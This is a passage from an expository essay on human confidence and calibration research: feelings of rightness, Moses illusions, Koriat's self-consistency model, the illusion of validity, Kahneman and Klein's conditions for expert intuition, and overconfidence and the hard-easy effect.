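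These results suggest that the feeling of being right depends on how easily the answer comes to mind, not on how long it takes to report. But 40 students are too few to reveal a small effect of reporting time, and the slow mouse was so plainly irrelevant that students may have discounted it. A response that takes more effort might still affect the feeling. In memory experiments, people who wrote words with their weaker hand expected to remember fewer of them, although they remembered just as many. Stewart and colleagues also can't tell whether people feel the ease directly or infer it from the time that passed.

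Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between a student's ratings and the time they took to start moving the mouse averaged only −0.17. Ackerman and Thompson list other cues, some of them misleading. The anagram HIWEN is harder to solve than HNWEI, but people expect it to be easier because they can pronounce it. Familiar subjects make people more confident in their logic, even though background knowledge can bias their conclusions.

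The ease of an answer is some evidence that it is right, since easy problems tend to get quick answers. But ease misleads when a problem invites a quick answer that is wrong. Thompson and Morsanyi warn that because so many intuitions come easily, people may make poor decisions based on intuitions they are confident in.

### Sensing an error without recognizing it

Wim De Neys and colleagues have found that a wrong answer that comes easily usually feels somewhat less right than a correct one, which suggests that people don't judge by ease alone. They compare two versions of a problem, one in which intuition conflicts with logic and one in which it doesn't.

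In one such problem, a psychologist has descriptions of 995 men and 5 women and draws one at random. It describes Sam, a 25-year-old writer who likes to shop and spends a lot on clothes. Many people conclude that Sam is a woman, even though almost all the descriptions are of men. In the control version there are 995 women and 5 men, so the stereotype and the numbers suggest the same answer. On problems of this kind, people typically report less confidence when the stereotype and the numbers conflict. If they ignored the numbers, they would be equally confident in both versions.

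People might have noticed the conflict only by deliberating, so Bago and De Neys (2017) made deliberation harder in the two-response procedure. Participants had to give their first answer before a deadline while holding a pattern in memory. They were still less confident in wrong answers to conflict problems than in right answers to control problems.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, applied this method to trick questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say "two" without noticing that it was Noah. In each of two experiments, 100 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions. Half were ordinary questions and half contained a false detail like "Moses", for which the right choice was "This question can't be answered in this form". People had five seconds to give their first answer in the first experiment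 and four in the second.

Answering twice might make people stick to their first answer to seem consistent. To check, the researchers gave the same questions to 50 other people, who answered only once and without time pressure. Their accuracy was 64%, almost the same as the 65% for final answers in the first experiment.

Average confidence in the quick answers was as follows.

| Quick answer | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
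|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, right | 90% | 87% |
| Ordinary question, wrong | 40% | 52% |
| Trick question, right | 94% | 88% |
| Trick question, wrong | 72% | 71% |

People who fell for the trick were 16 to 18 points less confident than people who answered an ordinary question correctly. The standardized difference (Cohen's d) in the researchers' statistical model was 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.24 in the second, which is small by the usual convention.

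Someone who had noticed the trick would know that "two" is wrong and put its chance of being correct near zero, not at 72%. In the first experiment, people got only 20% of the trick questions right on their first try. Their confidence on those questions averaged about 76% across right and wrong answers, so they were overconfident by about 56 percentage points. They were also much more confident in these mistakes than in their mistakes on ordinary questions, where they usually knew that they didn't know the answer. Beucler and colleagues claim only that confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, not that people were well calibrated.

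The doubt was also mostly about mistakes that people went on to correct. In the first experiment, confidence in those answers was 0.85 lower than on ordinary questions, on the same standardized scale. For mistakes that people kept after unlimited time to think, the difference was 0.13, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out "Don't know" answers. People kept a wrong answer on 63% of trick questions, so on most of these questions they had hardly any warning that they were wrong.

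When people changed their minds about a trick question, it nearly always helped. They went from wrong to right on 17% of trick questions and from right to wrong on about 1%. The logic problems showed a very different pattern, perhaps because "Moses" is obviously wrong once people notice it, whereas a second look at an argument can be as mistaken as the first.

To explain the doubt, De Neys proposes that fast reasoning can produce both a right intuition and a wrong one. The stronger intuition becomes the answer, and people feel more doubt when the two are closer in strength. Some of the evidence supports this. Among people who eventually got a trick question right, the first answer was already right 46% of the time in the first experiment and 28% in the second, so deliberation wasn't always necessary.

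A third experiment, with 200 people, tested the theory more directly by replacing "Moses" with a less convincing wrong name, "Goliath", and changing the other trick questions in the same way. If the theory is right, weaker tricks should produce more right answers and more doubt about wrong ones. The accuracy of quick answers to the trick questions rose from 14% to 29%, but average confidence in wrong answers barely changed, from 74% to 73%. Comparisons between individual questions showed the predicted pattern in some analyses but not in others. The evidence that people doubt their wrong answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why they do.

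In *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, Mata, Ferreira and Sherman gave 86 students the Cognitive Reflection Test and asked them how they had done. Students who gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three problems placed themselves, on average, around the 68th percentile, when they were actually around the 20th. Nearly all of them thought that most other students had given the same answers. Mata and colleagues argue that such people are aware only of the intuitive answer, whereas people who answer correctly have usually thought of the intuitive answer first and know it is wrong. Consistent with this, *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that in three of four studies, people were more confident in right answers to tricky problems than in right answers to plain ones.

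The two groups of researchers disagree less than it seems. Mata and colleagues asked for overall estimates after the test, which could easily miss a slight loss of confidence in single answers. A person can also feel that something is slightly wrong without knowing what the other answer is. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which researchers asked people directly about a feeling of error, which was stronger after wrong answers than after right ones. They add that it isn't clear whether this is a separate feeling or just a weak feeling of rightness. It's also unclear whether it would make people reconsider, because the participants couldn't change their answers.

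### Why confidence follows the popular answer

Beucler and colleagues suggest that a theory by the psychologist Asher Koriat may explain why people are so confident when they fall for a trick question. To illustrate the theory, suppose someone has to say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. They might think of Sydney's size, its opera house, or a school atlas that marked Canberra as the capital.

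*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that people draw a sample of considerations and base their confidence on how consistently the sample supports the answer they choose. Koriat compares this to a statistician judging a result from a sample. Confidence also depends, separately, on how many considerations come to mind. In this model, confidence estimates how likely a new sample would be to produce the same choice, not how likely the choice is to be right.

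People draw on much the same considerations when they answer a question. Koriat (2024) calls this shared pool "collective wisdomware". Suppose people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and 70% of the considerations in the pool favor Sydney. If each person draws five at random and goes with the majority, about 84% of people will choose Sydney, and on average 77% of their considerations will support that choice. Among the 16% who choose Canberra, average support will be 64%.

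If confidence follows this agreement, the people who are wrong will usually be more confident than the people who are right. AUROC for this question would be about 0.26, well below chance. If Sydney were the capital, the same people with the same thoughts would have an AUROC of about 0.74. Because the pool of considerations is misleading, drawing more of them makes the error more common, and with seven instead of five, 87% of people choose Sydney. In the signal-detection model, by contrast, an ideal observer is confidently wrong only when random noise is large.

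In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Koriat found that, for general-knowledge questions, confidence and accuracy were positively correlated when most people chose the right answer and negatively correlated when most chose the wrong one. Koriat (2011) found the same for perceptual judgments, and Koriat and Adiv (2015) review similar evidence from several other domains. Related work extends the effect to feelings of knowing about answers people haven't yet recalled.

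Nobody can observe the considerations, so the evidence for the sampling process is indirect. Koriat measured how many people made each choice and how consistently the same person made it again, and related both to people's confidence and to how long they took to choose. The theory fits well with the findings on ease, because an answer that most considerations support should also come quickly. Under the theory, people can also be very confident when the considerations agree but each one is poor evidence.

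Koriat's results complicate any general claim about how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In an ordinary quiz, confidence is a fairly good guide to accuracy because the popular answer is usually correct. A researcher who chooses only questions that mislead most people could make the same participants look worse than chance at recognizing their right answers. Asking other people may not reveal a confident mistake, since they are likely to have the same considerations in mind and be just as sure.

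## The illusion of validity, and when confident intuition can be trusted

People can stay confident in their judgments after learning that such judgments are usually poor. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noticed this in the 1950s, when he helped the Israeli army assess candidates for officer training. *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight strangers had to use a long log to get over a six-foot wall without letting themselves or the log touch the wall. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper, and then graded each man's ability to lead. They rarely had doubts, because each man seemed to have shown his true nature.

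Every few months, Kahneman and his fellow evaluators learned how earlier candidates had done at the officer-training school. Their predictions had been only slightly better than blind guesses. This discouraged them for a while, but when they returned to the obstacle field they felt just as sure about the next group. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, meaning confidence in a judgment that persists although the evidence behind it predicts little. He compared it to a visual illusion, which still looks real to someone who knows it is false.

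Kahneman's account is a recollection, and nobody measured his confidence before and after the bad news. But *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports figures from a similar setting, in which experienced Israeli officers predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates. The officers knew of research showing that their predictions correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the grades. With a correlation that low, the best predictions stay close to the average and vary only 20% to 40% as much as the grades do. The officers' predictions varied about as much as the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures. They predicted as if they could tell almost everything about how a candidate would do from a few days of tests.

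### Why agreement is so convincing

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people predict the outcome that best matches the evidence, and are confident if it matches much better than the alternatives. Consistent evidence produces a good match, so people are more confident predicting a B average for a student with two Bs than for one with an A and a C. Yet in the standard statistical model, the expected error is the same for both students.

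Consistency can even be a bad sign, because clues often agree when they measure the same thing. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of r = 0.5 with college grades, and a correlation of ρ with each other. The best combination of the two scores has a correlation of R with grades, where

R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

If the tests are unrelated, ρ is 0 and R is 0.71. If ρ is 0.8, R is 0.53, hardly better than the 0.50 from a single test. But the overlapping tests agree more often. If all the scores follow bell curves, these two tests put a student on the same side of the average 80% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated tests.

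The last row of the table gives the chance that a student who scored one standard deviation above average on every test they took will get above-average grades.

| | One test | Two unrelated tests | Two overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with grades | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| How often the tests agree | – | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of above-average grades | 72% | 92% | 74% |

A second good score should raise confidence a lot if the tests are unrelated and barely at all if they overlap. People's confidence did not follow this rule when Kahneman and Tversky asked them to predict grades from two pairs of tests. Participants were told that one pair was highly correlated, that the other was not, and that all four tests predicted grades equally well. They were more confident when predicting from the correlated pair (t = 4.80), whatever grade they predicted. The test names can't explain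 the result, because the researchers swapped them for half the participants.

In Koriat's theory, confidence reflects how consistently a person's considerations support an answer. That consistency can be misleading when the considerations share a source. Five considerations from the same newspaper article might feel like five reasons, though they provide little more evidence than one.

### More evidence and stronger evidence

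Additional information can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each one they answered the same 25 questions about him and rated their confidence. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have got 20% right. Accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Since everyone read about the same man, the result could partly reflect something peculiar about his case. But in *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) found that a variety of judgment tasks seemed easier to people than they were.

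People also tend to disregard how reliable their information is. Kahneman and Tversky gave three groups the same scores and asked them to predict students' grade averages. They told one group that the scores were the students' class standing, and another that they came from a test of "mental concentration", on which a student's result could change a lot with sleep and mood. The second group should have kept its predictions closer to the average because the test was unreliable, but its predictions varied almost as much as the first group's (standard deviations of 0.87 and 0.91 grade points). The third group was told that the scores came from a test of humor. Its predictions varied somewhat less (0.69), probably because a sense of humor seems less like academic ability.

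Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The weighing of evidence and the determinants of confidence*, gave a general account of when people are overconfident or underconfident. They distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). A letter of recommendation is strong if it is full of praise, and has weight if the writer is credible. If people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight, they will be overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot.

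Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force, included a draft of this work, from which the following figures come. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that landed on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of 12 sets of spins and estimated the chance that the coin favoured heads. The student whose estimates were closest to the correct ones won $20. If both sides were equally likely to be the favoured one beforehand, then

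odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Only the difference between heads and tails matters. Four of the sets had five more heads than tails, so all four justified the same confidence.

| Heads | Tails | Justified confidence | Students' median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students mostly responded to the proportion of heads. Across all 12 sets, strength influenced their estimates almost six times as much as weight, when the two should have mattered equally. Median confidence was never more than about 8 points too high but was up to 28 points too low, so the experiment is better evidence that people neglect weight than that they are overconfident.

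Another experiment in the draft, with 50 students, supports Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people judge how well the evidence fits one answer without properly considering the alternative. The students judged how likely it was that a coin was one that lands on heads 60% of the time, given that it had come up heads in 7 of 12 spins. If the only other possibility was a fair coin, those spins justified 54% confidence, and the students' median was 55%. If the other possibility was a coin that lands on heads only 25% of the time, the same spins justified 95% confidence, but the median was 65%.

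Students were more overconfident when predicting the behavior of a person they had just met than when predicting their own. After interviewing each other for five minutes, they predicted whether they and the other person would cooperate or compete in a series of games. They were 84% confident about themselves and right 81% of the time, but 83% confident about the other person and right 68% of the time. Griffin and Tversky would say that a short interview creates a strong impression that has little weight. That explanation fits the results, but students may also have been more accurate about themselves because people have some power to make predictions about their own behavior come true.

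A database of replications lists only one attempt to repeat Griffin and Tversky's work, by Antoniou and colleagues in 2015, and classes the outcome as mixed. They found that accounting for people's risk aversion significantly changed what could be concluded about how far their judgments depart from the correct probabilities. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested the idea in laboratory markets, where the strength and weight of information affected trading and prices as well as confidence. The traders did not recognize their own bias well enough to stop trading when it affected them.

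### Why experience may not correct it

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, explain why overconfident people often don't learn from their mistakes. People tend not to look for evidence that they are wrong, and the outcomes they do see depend partly on their own decisions. An employer, for example, learns how the people it hired turned out but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

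Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 80 of them would do well. The employer's impressions have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, the middle of the range for the Israeli officers. If the employer hires the 20 applicants who make the best impression, about 18 of them will do well, only two more than if the employer had hired at random. The 90% success rate makes the employer's judgment look excellent, even though about 62 of the 80 rejected applicants, or 77%, would also have done well. Training after hiring may also help people succeed who would otherwise have failed, which makes the employer's judgment look even better.

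Acting on a judgment sometimes makes it come true. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted, and every new case would have increased his confidence.

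Selective feedback can also make a judgment look worse than it is. The Israeli officers predicted grades only for successful candidates, so the correlation doesn't measure how well they identified the weakest ones. If an army accepts the better half of its candidates by assessment score, a correlation of 0.3 among those it accepts corresponds to about 0.46 among all candidates. The army assessments may therefore have been somewhat more useful than Kahneman's feedback suggested. But this doesn't explain why he remained confident despite feedback he believed.

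### Firefighters, nurses and the two conditions

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how professionals make decisions at work, began by studying intuition in people who were good at it. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when there is no time to list and compare options. The researchers expected commanders to consider just two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They recognized the type of fire, imagined carrying out the plan that came to mind, and used it if it seemed likely to work. If it didn't, they changed it or considered another.

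Similarly, some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of the signs hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed their findings with nurses at another hospital and used those findings to train new staff.

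Kahneman and Klein spent several years comparing their views and found that they agreed on most points. They adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition. A nurse recognizes a sick baby much as a child recognizes a dog. People can develop this skill only when two conditions are met.

- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Outcomes can still be uncertain. Poker qualifies because good bets reliably improve a player's chances, even though many of them lose.
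- People must have an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Kahneman thinks anesthesiologists have a better chance of developing good intuitions than radiologists do, because that depends on how soon and how clearly they discover their mistakes.

Kahneman and Klein judge that firefighting and much of medicine meet the first condition, but that stock picking and long-term political forecasting do not. They support the two conditions mainly by comparing professions. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise in several professions, including livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and not others.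 An auditor may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. It also leads to overconfidence, since people may not notice when they move from a task they have mastered to one they haven't.

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a later review, describes a clear consensus that predictable tasks and accurate feedback are important. It adds that hours of practice are a poor measure of the opportunity to learn. The familiar figure of 10,000 hours comes from studies of people who had become experts, and they may have kept practicing because they were talented. Some chess players have become grandmasters in only 3,000 hours. Other people stop improving because their practice no longer challenges them. A doctor who sees only simple cases for decades may not learn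 to handle hard ones.

Comparing professions provides weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the regularity of the environment or the quality of feedback, because livestock judges and stockbrokers differ in many other ways. Another weakness is the standard of success. Klein's field usually identifies experts by their reputation among colleagues, whereas Kahneman's compares their judgments with the best available statistical model. Larrick and Feiler warn that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without making accurate predictions, so they define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. In one of the studies they cite that measured accuracy directly, junior doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs more accurately if they first read a list of the visible features. The list made dermatologists and family doctors less accurate, which suggests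 that they had been picking out the right cues on their own.

The two conditions also may not be enough to produce skill. Kahneman and Klein say that talented people will eventually develop it if the cues are valid and the feedback is good. But they also mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to a player's appearance and too little to things that mattered more. The scouts' feedback may have been slow and selective, but if we blame the feedback every time experienced people fail, the theory becomes impossible to refute.

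### Judging confidence from the outside

Kahneman and Klein conclude that one should judge an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning it, not by how confident the person feels. They argue that "no subjective marker" distinguishes a correct intuition from one produced by an unreliable rule of thumb. A stock picker and a nurse may feel equally sure, even though only the nurse has valid cues.

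Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because even on trick questions people were somewhat less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. It is easier to defend as a claim about comparing different kinds of judgment. Confidence may help separate a nurse's better hunches from her worse ones but still be useless for deciding whether to trust nurses about infections more than traders about stocks.

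The outside test has the opposite limitation. Suppose a nurse's hunches about infection have been right 80% of the time. Someone who knows only this should be 80% confident in each new hunch. That confidence is well calibrated but, like judge A's constant 70%, doesn't discriminate between right and wrong hunches. Some of the information needed to tell them apart may be available only through the nurse's own doubts. I think it's best to use both sources, setting the average level of confidence from the record and adjusting it up or down according to the person's feelings, with larger adjustments if those feelings have proved more informative.

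Experts can sometimes sense that a quick judgment may be unreliable. Kahneman and Klein note that a good physician may realize that a patient's symptoms don't fit any familiar pattern and look further. They describe this as noticing something odd about the patient, not about one's own thinking, but either way the physician has a reason for doubt. A novice who has learned no patterns can't notice that the symptoms don't fit them. This is why experts may recognize when they don't know something, while people without expertise usually can't.

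Klein also finds that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and directly bear the consequences of their errors. If so, the conditions that produce skill also help make people aware of their limits. The finding does not establish how well calibrated these professionals are.

### Finding out whether an environment is regular

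The outside test is easy to apply when there is a long record of outcomes. Kahneman obtained eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers at an investment firm that rewarded them for performance. If some were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to do well every year. The average correlation between their rankings in each of the 28 pairs of years was 0.01. With that many advisers, luck alone would typically produce an average within about 0.04 of zero, so any lasting differences in skill were probably small. The advisers could still all have been equally skilled. Checking that would require comparing their results with the market as a whole, which at least two-thirds of mutual funds fail to match in any given year.

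People often need to decide whom to trust before such a record exists, but they can still ask whether valid cues are likely to exist. A burning building probably gives some physical warning before it collapses. But public information is unlikely to show that a stock is too cheap, because other investors would already have bought it and raised the price. This reasoning requires understanding how the environment works, which is harder for something like a new kind of job.

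Another check is whether people give the same answer when they judge the same case on different days. If they don't, at least one answer must be wrong, even if nobody yet knows which. Such inconsistency is common. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg took the judgments of 29 clinicians, who had classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests, and built a simple statistical model of each clinician. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, most plausibly because a model applies the clinician's approach the same way every time. Consistency is necessary for accuracy but doesn't prove it, since an astrologer can apply the same rules to every case and still be wrong.

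If there are records of how similar past cases turned out, a statistical model can search them for regularities. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that such models were more accurate than human judges in 63, about equally accurate in 65, and less accurate in eight. If a model beats chance, the environment has some regularity, even if people haven't learned to use it. A model's failure is weaker evidence that there is no regularity, because the data may lack the relevant cues. The nurses' cues, for example, would have been missing from any dataset built before researchers knew about them.

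Sometimes it takes years to find out whether experts' judgments can be trusted. When Philip Tetlock began studying experts' long-term political forecasts in the 1980s, nobody knew whether they would do well. It took about fifteen years to establish that they were no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible because history is too complex to predict that far ahead. The experts' failure is good evidence for this but not conclusive, since they might have missed cues that someone else could find. In forecasting tournaments in the 2010s, Tetlock and his colleagues found people who were consistently better than others at predicting political events months ahead. So the predictability of politics depends on how far ahead one looks, and a good record on questions about the next few months doesn't justify the same confidence about the next decade.

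## How overconfident people are, and who is well calibrated

Psychologists have published hundreds of studies of overconfidence, but they have used the word for three different errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), gave each its own name.

- Overestimation is believing that one did better than one really did. A student who thinks she got five questions right, when she got three, has overestimated her score.
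- Overplacement is believing that one did better compared with other people than one really did. A student who thinks she came top of the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. People who give a range for the length of the Nile, and are 90% sure of it, are overprecise if such ranges contain the true figure only half the time.

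The usual experiment can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who reports 90% confidence in each of a set of answers but gets only 70% of them right has both overestimated their performance and been too sure of what they know. Moore and Healy therefore asked people about their scores on whole quizzes.

In one study, 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, they estimated the probability of each possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Part of their pay was set by a proper scoring rule, under which honest reports earned the most on average.

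| Quiz | Average score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than other people. The pattern reversed on the easy quizzes, where they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than other people. This explains why researchers usually demonstrated overestimation with difficult trivia, while the most impressive demonstrations of overplacement came from easy tasks such as driving.

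Moore and Healy's explanation is that people compromise between the score they expected and their impression of how the quiz went:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and should be larger when the impression is less reliable. People know less about others' performance than their own, so w is larger for others. Suppose a student expected a score of 5 for everyone, and w is 0.2 for herself and 0.5 for others. If the quiz is hard and she gets 1, she will estimate 1.8 for herself and 3 for someone else. If it is easy and she gets 9, she will estimate 8.2 for herself and 7 for someone else.

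The students in the experiment expected an average score of 5.36 before each quiz. If their impressions were right on average, their estimates imply a w of about 0.17 on hard quizzes and 0.06 on easy ones. The lower value on easy quizzes makes sense because people can more easily tell whether they know the capital of the United States than whether they have correctly named the best-selling album of all time.

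On this account, overestimation and overplacement don't require vanity, since a sensible person with unreliable information would make the same errors. The theory also fits some findings that otherwise look contradictory. Smokers, for example, overestimate their chances of getting lung cancer yet believe they run less risk than other smokers.

Moore and Healy admit that their theory does little to explain overprecision, which the students showed on quizzes of every difficulty. The score ranges the students were about 90% confident in contained the true score only 73% of the time. They were most overprecise when they knew least. Their ranges contained the true score 55% of the time before they saw the quiz and 86% just after they took it.

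### Two-choice questions and the hard-easy effect

Much of the evidence on overconfidence comes from two-choice questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People choose an answer and state a confidence between 50%, which means a guess, and 100%. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1977, average confidence was 72.4% and accuracy was 63.8%, so people were overconfident by about 9 percentage points. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give these as typical results:

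| Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% |

People meant what they said, at least to the extent that they would bet money on answers they had called certain.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on sets of questions where they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets. Other researchers saw this pattern so often that some came to regard it as the main finding of the field. Researchers have since found it in language models too.

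Psychologists first looked for the cause of overconfidence in people's thinking. Koriat and colleagues suggested that people look for reasons that support the answer they have chosen, and Griffin and Tversky attributed the hard-easy effect to people neglecting the weight of evidence. In the 1990s, critics argued that much of the effect came from how researchers chose their questions and analysed the answers.

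### Whether the questions were fair

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed a theory of immediate confidence, the kind people feel without long reflection. Suppose a German has to say which of two cities is larger and doesn't know their populations. He might remember that only one has a football team in the top national league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 people, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. According to the theory, people have a good sense of such frequencies from experience, so he will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident.

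Suppose someone compares pairs of cities using a rule that is right for 91% of pairs, and is 91% confident in each answer. He will be well calibrated if the pairs are a random sample. But quiz writers like surprising questions. If a quiz writer starts with 100 pairs, 91 of which follow the rule, and keeps all 9 exceptions but only 21 of the others, the same person with the same knowledge will be right 70% of the time and still 91% confident. For example, nearly everyone gets it wrong when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north (the answer is Rome), and a quiz writer is much more likely to choose that question than whether Berlin is farther north than Rome.

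To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The other asked about the populations of all 300 possible pairs of 25 large West German cities, which the researchers had drawn at random.

| | General-knowledge quiz | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
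| Share right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Share right at "100%" | 72.4% | 90.8% |

The students were overconfident by 14 points on the quiz but, on average, were not overconfident on the city pairs. A second experiment with 97 students had similar results, except that they were also overconfident on the city pairs, by 2 to 4 points depending on the response scale.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the quiz, these estimates were only about one answer too low on average, even though their confidence in single answers was much too high. On the city pairs, the estimates were about nine answers too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues think that people judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but judge a total by how they usually do on quizzes, which they know to be tricky. If so, the students knew enough to correct their confidence in single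 answers but didn't.

Griffin and Tversky replied that the city pairs were easier than the quiz, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference. They reported overconfidence on questions comparing pairs of US states, which were about as hard as the Konstanz quiz. When asked which state had the higher education level, for example, people got 49% right, no better than guessing.

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) collected results for 130 sets of two-choice questions. Of these, 35 were random samples from a defined population, such as all the world's countries, and the rest were not chosen at random. Average confidence was 73% for both types, but accuracy was 72% on the random samples and 64% on the others. People were therefore overconfident by 1 percentage point on the random samples and by 9 points on the others.

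Juslin and colleagues then compared selected and random questions of equal difficulty, using sets from the harder part of the range, on which people got 65% right on average. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 points on the random ones. Selection therefore increases overconfidence even when difficulty is equal, but it doesn't explain all of it, because people were still somewhat overconfident on the hard random questions.

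### What noise can produce

In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed out that random error alone can make a well-calibrated person look overconfident. People don't always turn the same feeling of confidence into the same number. Someone who should say 70% might say 60% on one question and 80% on the next.

Suppose a person answers 400 questions, and their underlying confidence is perfectly calibrated. It is 60% on 100 questions, 70% on 200 and 80% on 100, so they get 60, 140 and 80 right. But the confidence they state has random errors. It matches their underlying confidence on only half of the questions, and is 10 points too low on a quarter and 10 points too high on a quarter.

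| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| 70% | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 80% | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 90% | 25 | 20 | 80% |

Every answer given at 90% came from an underlying confidence of 80%, so the person looks 10 points overconfident there. At 50% they look 10 points underconfident. The calibration curve is too flat, much like the curves from real experiments, even though this person has no bias.

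Noise in stated confidence can also create a hard-easy effect, because the scale has ends. Suppose a person faces two-choice questions so hard that every answer is a guess. They can't state less than 50%, so noise can only raise their ratings. If a quarter of the ratings rise to 60%, average confidence is 52.5% and the person looks overconfident. On questions so easy that they are always certain and always right, noise can only lower their ratings. If a quarter fall to 90%, average confidence is 97.5% and they look underconfident.

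Chance errors in measuring accuracy also contribute to the pattern. Juslin and colleagues imagine four groups of answers, each with an average confidence of 75% and a true 75% chance of being right. By chance, people get 80% right in two groups and 70% right in the other two. The groups with 70% then seem harder and overconfident by 5 points, while the groups with 80% seem easier and underconfident by 5 points. This happens because the same chance errors affect both how hard the questions seem and how overconfident people seem on them.

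Juslin and colleagues tried to remove the effects of both noise in stated confidence and luck from 17 random samples of questions from their own laboratory. They estimated that stated confidence typically strayed from underlying confidence by about 14 points, and subtracted the hard-easy effect that this noise would produce at the ends of the scale. To correct for luck, they used one half of each set to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. In the original data, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After both corrections, it fell by 2 points, which was not statistically different from zero.

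However, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 0.7, so a fairly large hard-easy effect could still exist. Juslin and colleagues themselves advise caution, because each correction depends on assumptions, and errors in those assumptions could add up. Their results give good reason to doubt the size of the raw effect, but they don't show that the effect is an illusion.

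Noise explains the average overconfidence in the older studies less well. In the example with 400 answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, because the errors cancel out except near the ends of the scale. The 9 points of overconfidence on selected questions must come mostly from something else, and the choice of questions is the best candidate. People therefore seem close to calibrated, on average, when they answer ordinary factual questions about familiar subjects, but they are overconfident when the questions are trickier than experience has prepared them for.

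The cause of the gap between confidence and accuracy matters less to someone who has to rely on stated confidence, because the correction is the same whether the gap comes from bias or noise.

### Ranges that are too narrow

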